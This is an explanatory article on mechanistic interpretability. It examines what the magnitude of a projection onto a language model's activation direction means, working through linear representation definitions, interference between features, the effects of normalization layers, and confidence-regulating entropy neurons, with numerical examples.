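# What the size of a projection onto an activation direction encodes

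## What a projection is, and four things its size could mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from the numbers inside it. Much of this work assumes that a network represents a concept (warmth, refusal, the French language) as a direction in the space of those numbers. Given a piece of text, a researcher can measure how far along that direction the network's internal state lies, which gives a single number. Papers usually treat a bigger number as "more" of the concept, but they are less consistent about what "more" means. A high reading on a warmth direction might mean that warmth has come up at all, that the network has strong evidence for it, that something is very warm, or that the temperature is 80 °C.

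### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector or activation. Each list has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers in the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) searched for latitudes, longitudes and dates in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers give a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so activations have lengths and angles between them.

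Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream at any layer as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have written into it. A normalization step rescales the vector each time a layer reads it.

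A direction is a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. It is positive when the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees and negative when the angle is greater. The norm of an activation is its length. Dividing the projection by the norm gives the cosine of the angle, which ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the activation's length.

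Take a toy network with two numbers per token and a warmth direction of (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Projection on warmth | Norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| (3, −1) | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 2.24 | 0.89 |

The activations (1, 0.5) and (3, −1) have the same projection onto the warmth direction, even though (3, −1) is nearly three times as long, because (3, −1) is mostly perpendicular to that direction. Doubling (1, 0.5) to (2, 1) doubles the projection and the norm but leaves the cosine unchanged. Two papers can therefore rank the same texts differently if one reports projections and the other reports cosines.

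*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) splits any activation into a part along the direction and a part perpendicular to it. For the activation (1, 0.5) and the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), these parts are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.3). Adding one more unit of the direction gives (1.6, 1.3), which doubles the projection and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Doubling the whole activation would also double the perpendicular part.

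The residual stream is a sum, so the projection at layer 20 adds up the positive and negative contributions of every layer so far. Other concepts can also contribute to it. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. If the directions for warmth and summer have a dot product of 0.2, an activation that holds 1.0 of summer and nothing else still has a projection of 0.2 on warmth. A small positive projection may therefore come entirely from overlap with other directions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe this effect, usually called interference, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical account of the field's findings.

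### Three tools

A linear probe is a formula that a researcher fits to predict a label from activations. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. The weights, rescaled to length 1, give a direction. Researchers can also find a direction with less computation by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set. To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and looks for a change in the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It gives each direction a non-negative coefficient, called the feature activation. This coefficient is related to the projection but not identical to it, because the SAE computes it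 with a separate set of weights and training tends to push it too low.

The gap between reading and writing features is general. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the one that reads it out can be almost perpendicular, unless both have lengths close to 1. So "the warmth direction" can mean either vector, and a probe finds the one that reads the feature out.

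### Four readings of one number

Suppose three texts project at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on a warmth direction.

On the presence reading, all that matters is whether the projection exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the text at 0.2 does not involve warmth, and the texts at 0.6 and 1.0 involve it equally. On the confidence reading, the projection measures the probability the network assigns to the text being about warmth, which is low at 0.2, above one half at 0.6 and close to 1 at 1.0. On the intensity reading, the projection measures how warm things are, from slightly warm at 0.2 to hot at 1.0. On the scalar-value reading, the projection encodes a temperature under some fixed conversion. For example, multiplying by 100 and subtracting 20 gives 0, 40 and 80 °C.

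Intensity and scalar value are easy to confuse, but they differ at the low end. A text about ice has little warmth in it, but it has as definite a temperature as a text about a furnace. Similarly, Cape Town's latitude marks a different position on a map from Oslo's, not a smaller amount of latitude.

Everyday sentences rarely separate the four meanings, because sentences that clearly mention warmth often describe considerable warmth. Clear but mild sentences, such as "The bathwater was lukewarm", separate them better. So do extreme but ambiguous ones, such as "By noon the boardroom was boiling", which may be about tempers.

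| Reading | Lukewarm bath (clear, mild) | Boiling boardroom (ambiguous, extreme) | Doubling the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Above the cutoff, like a hot bath | On one side or the other, with no meaningful in-between | No effect unless the value crosses the cutoff |
| Confidence | High | Middling | The output commits more firmly to warmth as the topic; the bath stays lukewarm |
| Intensity | Low | High | The bath becomes hot |
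| Scalar value | The value for about 35 °C | The value for a very hot room, if the network settles on the literal sense | The temperature shifts as the conversion dictates: 40 °C becomes 100 °C |

In a real network, the projection could combine quantities from more than one row. If it encoded something like confidence multiplied by intensity, the bath might score 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 and the boardroom 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4, a pair of values that matches neither confidence alone nor intensity alone.

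Researchers have not agreed on what the size of a projection means. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark summarized the field's hypothesis as projection revealing the "presence or strength" of a feature, which covers at least two of the rows. Braun interprets magnitude as strength, using sentiment and object size as examples, but adds that it might mean something else for unordered categories such as languages or animals. Interpretability software now has the intensity reading built in. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to build a direction from 25 pairs of contrasting sentences, then to interpret the sign of a score as the side of the concept and its magnitude as "how strongly" the target leans that way.

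Beckmann and Queloz propose that what the projection's size encodes depends on the concept. For gradable properties such as weight, loudness or redness, they expect it to follow the degree of the property in the scene. For entities and properties that do not come in degrees, they expect it to reflect how strongly the input gives evidence for the entity or property, or how salient the input makes it. This proposal is sensible, and it would treat the projection for warmth as a measure of intensity. But it groups evidence with salience, which can differ. If a tax return mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in passing, the reference is unmistakable even though the bridge is hardly the subject of the text.

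Support for the confidence reading is weaker than it first appears. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) has a section headed "Sign encodes content, magnitude encodes confidence". Its experiment set every number in the final activation to the same size and kept only the signs, which preserved 56 to 94% of top-5 next-token accuracy across four models. This tested the vector's individual entries rather than its projection onto a concept direction, and it showed that sizes are partly dispensable, not that they measure confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answers a multiple-choice question predict the confidence it then states. But confidence is itself the concept in that case, and a network may well have a direction for its own certainty while its warmth direction tracks degrees of warmth.

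### Order and spacing

The readings also differ in what arithmetic they allow. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, where second comes ahead of third but the gap between them could be any size. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts. Ratios may still mean nothing because the zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. Intensity needs only an ordinal scale. A scalar value with a linear conversion needs an interval scale, and the effect of doubling a projection then depends on where the zero falls. Under the conversion above, doubling 0.2 adds 20 degrees and doubling 0.6 adds 60.

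Two common statistics can show this difference. Suppose the texts at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 concern temperatures of 0, 10 and 80 °C. The Spearman correlation is 1 because it compares only ranks, and the order is perfect. The best straight line through the three points has an R² (the share of the variance it predicts) of about 0.84, because the spacing doesn't match. Gurnee and Tegmark saw a similar gap in Llama-2. They reduced the activations to the few directions with the most variance, then added more. As they did, the rank correlation with true places and dates rose much faster than R². They concluded that the probe needed the extra parameters to convert the model's coordinates into literal ones.

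Even a high R² doesn't show whether the spacing between projections comes from the network or from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could build a latitude scale from a network that has none. Suppose the network has one yes-or-no feature per country. A probe can weight each feature by its country's latitude and add them up, which places every city at the latitude of its country's center. The projection on the probe's direction then looks like a scalar value, even though the network represents only which country the city is in. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by keeping whole countries out of the probe's training data, and the results counted against it without ruling it out.

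### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The network uses it if changing it changes what the network does. Barez and colleagues list several ways information can be decodable but unused. For example, the probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the label, or the activations may carry leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. Even when the network does use a projection, it may use the size differently from how a probe does. A probe might recover temperature to the nearest degree from a projection that later layers only compare with a cutoff.

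Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that how well probes can decode a count from activations doesn't always match whether those activations affect the model's answer. They trained an image model to count up to ten shapes, then copied activations from its run on one picture into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying the activation of a shape that appeared in both pictures could flip the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layers, probes decoded the count from the same image patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations of those patches didn't change the answer. The evidence comes from a single model and 20 picture pairs.

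In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether the size of a projection predicts behavior. People take different risks after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether the loss was settled, they built a direction in the small model Gemma 3 4B. Projections onto it also separated the two conditions in new prompts. At first, size seemed to predict behavior too, since an increase of one standard deviation in the projection was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale up to 1,000. After controls for factors such as the topic of the prompt and the amount at stake, the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 5 francs. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection correlated at 0.07 with the difference in wager and at 0.001 with the difference in risk preference.

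Those last correlations would still fit a network that uses the direction as a switch, where all that matters is which side of the cutoff the projection falls on. The steering results make that less likely. Steering toward "settled" at several strengths, and toward "on paper" at one, left the median wager unchanged, and the mean rose slightly in both directions. However, about a quarter of the prompts gave no usable comparison, and an intervention that fails at one layer doesn't rule out a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues make the same point about experiments that delete a direction and find the behavior intact.

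A probe's direction can also combine features that the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. The features that best matched the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12% with those the model's output was most sensitive to. Deleting the shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features mainly affected the probe's reading. Part of the size of such a projection therefore comes from features that have little effect on the model's output.

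## What definitions of a linear representation say about size

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions. Most later work builds on the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and traces the rise to the 2022 definition.

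### A sum of values times directions

Elhage and colleagues start from features, which are roughly properties of the input that a network keeps track of. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ. When several features are active with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

If warmth has the value 0.5 and French has the value 2, the activation is half the warmth vector plus twice the French vector. The network may compute those values from the text in a nonlinear way, but the activation must be a linear function of the values.

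The definition doesn't specify what the values measure. Elhage and colleagues set each value to zero with a certain probability and otherwise drew it evenly from the range 0 to 1. They call the even spread arbitrary. They then trained a small network to compress the values into fewer numbers and recover them, with a penalty on the squared error. The network therefore had to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6, not just record whether a value was present. But the values were random, so 0.3 could stand for a probability as easily as for a degree. Language model training has no such penalty. It rewards good predictions of the next token, so it favors preserving the size of a value only where size helps with prediction.

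Later papers specify the value in different ways. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, run experiments in which a value is 1 if a word appears in a passage and 0 if it doesn't. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* allows any number that depends only on the text, such as its sentiment. This rules out defining the value as the network's confidence, because two networks can have different confidence about the same text. If a network is uncertain whether a text is about dogs, this framework can only treat the uncertainty as an error in the stored value.

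The definitions also don't fix the units. Doubling W₁ and halving x₁ leaves the activation unchanged, so 0.5 of warmth and 2 of French can be compared only after someone has fixed the lengths of the vectors. One convention is to give every direction a length of 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that uniformly rescaling the activation space preserves angles but changes absolute lengths. They find both kinds of quantity in a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. The study reports two interventions as evidence for a single refusal direction, even though adding the refusal vector to a model's activations depends on the vector's length and deleting everything along its direction does not.

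### Intensity as distance from zero

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, revised the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. He thought the original combined two claims: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second claim and defined linearity by two conditions. "Composition as addition" means that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a feature becomes more intense when its vector gets longer without changing direction.

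A feature can then occupy several dimensions. Suppose a network represents color in a plane, with red at (1, 0) and the other hues at other angles. The points (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4) lie in the same direction from zero, so they have the same hue, but (3, 4) is five times as intense. Olah calls the half-line from zero through both points a "ray". The ray a point lies on determines its hue, and its distance from zero determines its intensity.

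With such a feature, the projection onto a single direction depends on both hue and intensity. The points (3, 4) and (3, 0) both have a projection of 3 onto the red direction, although (3, 0) is pure red at intensity 3 and (3, 4) is another hue at intensity 5. The projection equals the intensity only for points on the red ray.

Olah leaves "intensity" undefined, so it could mean either degree or confidence. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that angles can carry meaning as long as intensity scales linearly. They separate gradable properties from everything else, which in effect gives intensity two meanings. Olah considered a third condition, that a linear formula should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure how to formalize it or whether it belonged in the definition. Braun treats a similar condition as a separate property called "scalability". In Braun's list, a feature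 is linear if it correlates with the projection onto a direction, but its strength rises steadily with the multiple of that direction only if it is also scalable. A feature can therefore be linear in Braun's sense even when the size of the multiple gives little information.

### Why a date is not an intensity

Suppose a network stores years along one ray from zero, with 1800 at distance 18 and 1900 at distance 19. Under Olah's definition, the two years have the same meaning at slightly different intensities. But 1900 isn't "more year" than 1800, or the year 950 at double strength. Either this arrangement is not a linear representation in Olah's sense, or scaling must represent something besides intensity. Prieto and colleagues take the second view. They distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features, and scaling a value-coding feature gives a different value rather than a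 stronger one.

A constant offset helps somewhat. Olah notes that a bias can move the zero point, and Yao and colleagues add a vector b, the same for every input, to give b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. If the new zero is at 1850 and one unit is a century, 1800 sits at −0.5, 1900 at 0.5 and 1950 at 1. The years 1800 and 1900 then point in opposite directions, but 1900 and 1950 still point in the same one. One could call the position "lateness relative to 1850", which does come in degrees, although the choice of 1850 is arbitrary. A worse problem is that a text with no date also has a value of zero, just like a text about 1850.

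The offset works better if it belongs to the date feature and appears only when a date does. Suppose a date in the text adds p units of a "date is present" direction and y units of a perpendicular "year" direction, and the ratio y/p gives how many centuries after 1850 the date falls.

| Text | p | y | y/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1900 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1950 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
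| 1900, at double intensity | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Each year now has its own angle, and scaling the pair (p, y) changes the intensity without changing the year. This satisfies both of Olah's conditions. But the projection on the year direction no longer determines the year, because it is 1.0 for both an ordinary mention of 1950 and an intense mention of 1900. A linear probe could easily fail to reveal this. If every text in its training data mentions a date with about the same intensity, p hardly varies, and the probe can recover the year from y alone.

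### Order without a zero

Other definitions use only the differences between activations, so they don't depend on where zero lies. Adding the same offset to two activations leaves their difference unchanged. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) defines linearity this way for properties such as birth year and population, adapting earlier definitions by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues.

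Take two people, i and j, with different birth years and with activations xᵢ and xⱼ. The model represents birth year linearly if the difference xᵢ − xⱼ lies in the cone of a steering vector u, which is the set of all positive multiples of u:

Cone(u) = {αu : α > 0}

The cone condition alone does not constrain order, so Heinzerling and Inui add a second definition. Suppose person h was born after i, and i after j. The differences from the earliest-born person, j, are xₕ − xⱼ = αₕⱼu and xᵢ − xⱼ = αᵢⱼu. The representation is monotonic if αₕⱼ > αᵢⱼ, which means a later birth year always lies further along u.

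The definition requires only an ordinal scale, so a network that stores the logarithm of a city's population satisfies it as well as one that stores the population. It applies only to things that have the property, so it doesn't specify where a text without a birth year should fall.

The cone definition is far too strict if the same u has to serve for every pair of people. The activations for the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, and a footballer born in 1957 could then differ only along u, even though the two men also differ in name, nationality and profession. Activations for everyone in the dataset would have to lie on a single line. The wording also permits a different u for each pair, but then any pair meets the condition, because u can be the difference between the two activations. Heinzerling and Inui's experiments test whether larger shifts along a direction produce larger changes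 in the model's answers, not whether activations meet the exact condition. A usable version for probing would let activations differ in other ways and require only that their projections onto u put people in order of birth, which a Spearman correlation measures.

### Concepts with two values

Heinzerling and Inui adapted definitions made for concepts with two values, such as male and female. As Lee and colleagues describe this work, Park and colleagues built their theory on pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They asked whether the differences share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They then showed that these three questions are equivalent, given a suitable way of computing dot products. Jiang and colleagues showed how standard next-token training encourages linear structure.

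Both theories describe the last step of a language model. The model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for each possible next token, raises e to the power of each result, and rescales the numbers to sum to 1. The odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore e raised to the dot product of the activation with the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". If that dot product is 0, the two words are equally likely. If it is 2, "queen" is about 7 times as likely, and if it is 4, about 55 times, because doubling the dot product squares the odds.

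In this case, the size of a projection has an exact meaning, which is the model's relative confidence in two next words. The theory's concept has only two possible values, so size can reflect only which value applies or how probable it is, not degrees of femininity.

That leaves continuous quantities unexplained, even if they are broken into yes-or-no questions. For a birth year, the questions could be whether the person was born in 1810 or later, in 1820 or later, and so on up to 1890. If all nine questions shared one direction, the projection would rise by a step with each yes answer, and so with the year. But the theories give no reason why nine separate concepts should share a direction, or why the steps should be equal. The projection would also fail to distinguish uncertainty from an intermediate value. If each question contributed its probability of a yes, a network that gave 1820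 and 1880 a probability of one half each would have an expected count of 5 yes answers, the same as a network that gave 1850 a probability of 1.

Lee and colleagues also note that the proofs cover only the last layer, so they don't justify claims about earlier layers. They add that features such as the Golden Gate Bridge have no natural opposite to pair them with. But Park and colleagues later extended their framework to nested categories, such as mammals within animals.

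### Errors from other features

Even if the sum of values times directions describes a network perfectly, a projection can give the wrong value. Suppose a feature has a true value of 0.5, and two other features are active with values of 2 and 1. All three directions have length 1, and the cosines between the feature's direction and the other two are 0.1 and −0.05. The projection is then

0.5 + (2 × 0.1) + (1 × −0.05) = 0.65

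The interference inflates the projection by 30%. If the true value were 5, the projection would be 5.15, an error of only 3%. If the true value were 0, the projection would still be 0.15. The other features add the same 0.15 whatever the true value is, so the error matters most when that value is small. If the cosines had the opposite signs, a feature with a true value of 0.15 would have a projection of exactly 0. A small projection is therefore weak evidence that a feature is present, and even weaker evidence of its degree.

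*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that if at most k features are active, with values no larger than 1, and every overlap is below ε/k, the total error is less than ε. With 20 active features and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound requires each overlap to be below 0.005. The paper also proves that its lower limit on the number of neurons holds when features are yes-or-no and a probe only has to classify them. So for a fixed tolerance, a network wouldn't save many neurons by storing only whether a feature is present instead of its graded value.

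Interference may affect the network less than it affects a researcher who projects onto the feature's own direction. The same paper shows, using features for cats and happiness, that a reading vector can recover one feature exactly if the vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, even when the two features' directions overlap. In the example above, a reading vector perpendicular to both of the other features could return 0.5.

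Networks can also discard small readings. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, the output step adds a negative bias and then sets anything below zero to zero. With a bias of −0.15, the reading of 0.65 becomes 0.5, and the spurious reading of 0.15 becomes 0. But a genuine value of 0.1 with no interference also becomes 0. This filter gives any reading at or below the cutoff the same output as an absent feature, and it preserves differences in size only above the cutoff.

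Interference can also carry useful information. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. When the compressed representation was small or training penalized large weights, the networks gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, so "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". In the simplest linear case, where the correlations are strong enough for a perfect reconstruction, a word whose vector has a squared length of 0.4 supplies 40% of its own reading, and the words that usually accompany it supply the other 60%. If a passage mentioned Christmas without any of those words, the reading for "Christmas" would be too low. The reading would therefore partly measure how typical the surrounding words are, which resembles the strength of the evidence for Christmas,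 even though every value in the training data was 0 or 1.

### Quantities without a direction

A network need not store every quantity it uses along a direction. Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with separating a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Smith doubts the strong version, partly because a system can act on something without representing it explicitly. So failing to find a "danger" direction wouldn't show that the network is insensitive to danger. That sensitivity might be spread over many computations, none of which stores an amount of danger.

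Defenders can reply by broadening what counts as a feature, but redescribing a feature also changes what its size measures. Elhage and colleagues had already remarked that even nonlinear encodings can be redescribed as linear ones with "more exotic features", and Olah's revision allows circular features such as the days of the week. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The choice of feature also matters for amounts, since a projection that tracks a city's population poorly may track its logarithm well.

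## What normalization layers keep and discard

The linear representation hypothesis describes an activation as a sum of vectors whose sizes carry meaning. Each transformer layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that processes each token on its own. In most transformers, a normalization layer rescales the activation in the residual stream to a standard length before either sublayer receives it. The projection a researcher measures in the stream therefore differs from the one the next sublayer receives.

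### The two formulas

Language models mostly use one of two normalization layers. For an activation x with d numbers, they compute

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d numbers, ‖x‖ is the norm, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ is multiplication of entries in matching positions. The gains (γ and g) and the offsets (β) are lists of d numbers that the model learns in training and then applies to every token.

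The activation (7, 1, 1, 7) has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 3 and a norm of 10. If we ignore the gains, the offsets and the constant ε, LayerNorm subtracts 4 and divides by 3, which gives (1, −1, −1, 1). RMSNorm divides by 10/√4 = 5, which gives (1.4, 0.2, 0.2, 1.4). Doubling the activation to (14, 2, 2, 14) also doubles the mean, the standard deviation and the norm, so both outputs stay the same. Including ε makes this slightly inexact, but the difference is noticeable only for activations close to zero.

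Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the same operation geometrically. LayerNorm removes the activation's component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and rescales the rest to length √d, while RMSNorm only rescales. The removal could distort the projection onto any concept direction that overlaps with (1, 1, …, 1). But in the seven models they tested, activations had on average no component along that vector, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm do nearly the same thing in practice. They also point out that the gains and offsets cannot restore the original length, because it varies between tokens and the same gains and offsets apply to every token.

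### What a sublayer receives along a direction

Normalization discards the norm but keeps the size of a projection relative to the rest of the vector. The toy activations (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) become identical after rescaling, so the next sublayer receives the same input for both. It receives a different input for (3, −1), even though that activation started with the same projection on warmth as (1, 0.5).

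In general, suppose an activation has a projection p on some direction, and everything perpendicular to that direction has length R. By Pythagoras, the norm is √(p² + R²). After rescaling to length 1, the projection is

p / √(p² + R²)

which is the cosine between the activation and the direction. RMSNorm then multiplies every reading by the same constant, √d. With R = 10, the formula gives these values:

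| p | Projection after rescaling | Scale of all other content, compared with p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Doubling p from 2 to 4 nearly doubles the reading, but doubling it from 20 to 40 raises the reading by only 8%. At p = 20, the other content reaches the sublayer at 0.45 of its original size. A very large projection therefore acts mainly by shrinking the other content, which also limits what steering with large coefficients can achieve.

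This derivation ignores the learned gains, which multiply each entry by its own factor. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that folding the gains and offsets into the next layer's weights doesn't change what the model computes. The gains therefore affect which direction a sublayer reads, but the division by the vector's length remains.

As long as p is below about a third of R, the curve stays within roughly 5% of a straight line. If R is the same for every text, an intensity or a scalar value stored in this range would reach the next sublayer with its spacing almost intact. If R varies, even the order can change. An activation with p = 4 and R = 10 gives a reading of 0.37, while one with p = 6 and R = 20 gives 0.29. A linear probe on the raw stream would rank the second activation higher, although the next sublayer receives a lower reading from it.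 To find out what a sublayer receives, a researcher should measure projections after normalization.

The ratio between two projections doesn't depend on R, because normalization divides both by the same number. A year stored as the ratio of a "year" component to a "date is present" component would therefore be unchanged. A network could preserve any other absolute quantity by keeping a reference component of fixed size in every activation. If the reference is always 5 before normalization, a sublayer can still detect whether p exceeded 5 by comparing the two normalized values. Activations can therefore store scalar values despite normalization, but a single projection may not be enough to recover them.

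### How the norm affects later layers

Although no sublayer receives the norm directly, the norm affects how far a later addition can turn the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of norm 10 by 45 degrees, but one of norm 100 by only about 6 degrees.

The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth. Gupta and colleagues found this growth when they passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through their seven models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and it was extreme in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Suppose an early layer writes 5 units of warmth into an activation, bringing its norm to 10, and no later layer writes along the warmth direction. If the norm reaches 50 by the last layer, the raw projection is still 5, but the normalized projection has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. Comparing raw projections across layers would miss this decline.

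Layers also undo part of what earlier layers write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the vector each layer adds to the stream and the vector the next layer adds. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average was around −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, so each layer partly cancelled the one before. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 numbers would usually have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size, the next layer's opposition increased almost linearly. The next layer completely removed a unit added along some directions but amplified a unit added along others by about half.

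Patrawala and colleagues consider one possible cause, which they call "layernorm blindness". A sublayer must write 10 units to turn an activation of norm 10 by 45 degrees, and 100 units to turn one of norm 100 by the same angle, but its normalized input can be identical in both cases. Training might therefore favor sublayers that write too much, with the next layer removing the excess.

They conclude that the sublayers' lack of access to the norm is at most a contributing cause of the cancellation. If excess length were the main problem, the next layer should shrink the whole contribution rather than select parts of it. Models with other arrangements of normalization layers also count against the explanation. Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each sublayer as well as the input, which should make the norm more predictable, yet it shows more cancellation than the first Gemma. OLMo 2 normalizes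 the outputs instead of the inputs, so the norm is available to its sublayers, and they still cancel each other. GPT-2 normalizes the inputs in the usual way but shows no consistent cancellation.

A large projection may be short-lived. If a researcher measures the projection onto a warmth direction right after a layer has added to it, the next layer may remove much of it. Measuring the same direction one layer later would show whether the projection persists.

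### Neurons that regulate confidence

A final normalization layer rescales the network's last activation, and a matrix called the unembedding then converts the result into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Some directions in the activation have almost no effect on the logits. If the model adds length along those directions, the normalization shrinks everything else, and the logits move closer together. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. For example, doubling the activation's norm in this way cuts a logit lead of 4 for "queen" over "king" to 2, which lowers the odds from about 55:1 to about 7:1.

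*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" that work like this. Each neuron is one unit inside an MLP and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. For entropy neurons, this vector is unusually long and lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding discards. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding discards about a dozen of the 768 dimensions.

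To test the mechanism, the researchers set a neuron to its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text and recorded how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed. They then repeated the test while holding the divisor in the final normalization fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

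In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages that each appeared twice in a row. The model becomes very confident during the second copy because it can predict each token from the first copy. When the researchers capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average for the first copy, the entropy of the predictions (how widely they spread over different tokens) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

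This is good evidence that some sizes in the network regulate confidence in the next-token prediction as a whole. The model controls this confidence through directions that don't represent any particular word. This doesn't contradict the claim that normalization discards the norm, because the change that reaches the unembedding is a relative one: a smaller share of the vector lies in the directions that affect the logits.

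The link between projections and odds is exact only after the final normalization. Before it, the same projection could correspond to very different odds for different tokens, depending on how much length the entropy neurons have added.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, later tested the same mechanism by replacing the normalization divisor in GPT-2 Medium with a constant and training the model further to adapt. Setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the new one. The new model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, roughly the difference between choosing evenly among 17 tokens and among 13.

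How much calibration worsened is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.034 for the new model and 0.0019 for the original, but the confidence interval for the original is 0.018 to 0.020. The gap grew about eighteenfold if the interval has the misplaced decimal point, or not quite twofold if the average does. The entropy neurons may not account for the whole increase. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other parts of the model also work less well with unnormalized inputs, and the neurons had already weakened in a comparison model that received the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

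### Very long activations on a few tokens

Some tokens have far larger norms than the rest. In the GPT-2 Medium models with LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, close to ten times the norm of other tokens. Heimersheim also had to treat the first token and end-of-text tokens separately in GPT-2 Small, because the entries of their activation vectors vary much more widely.

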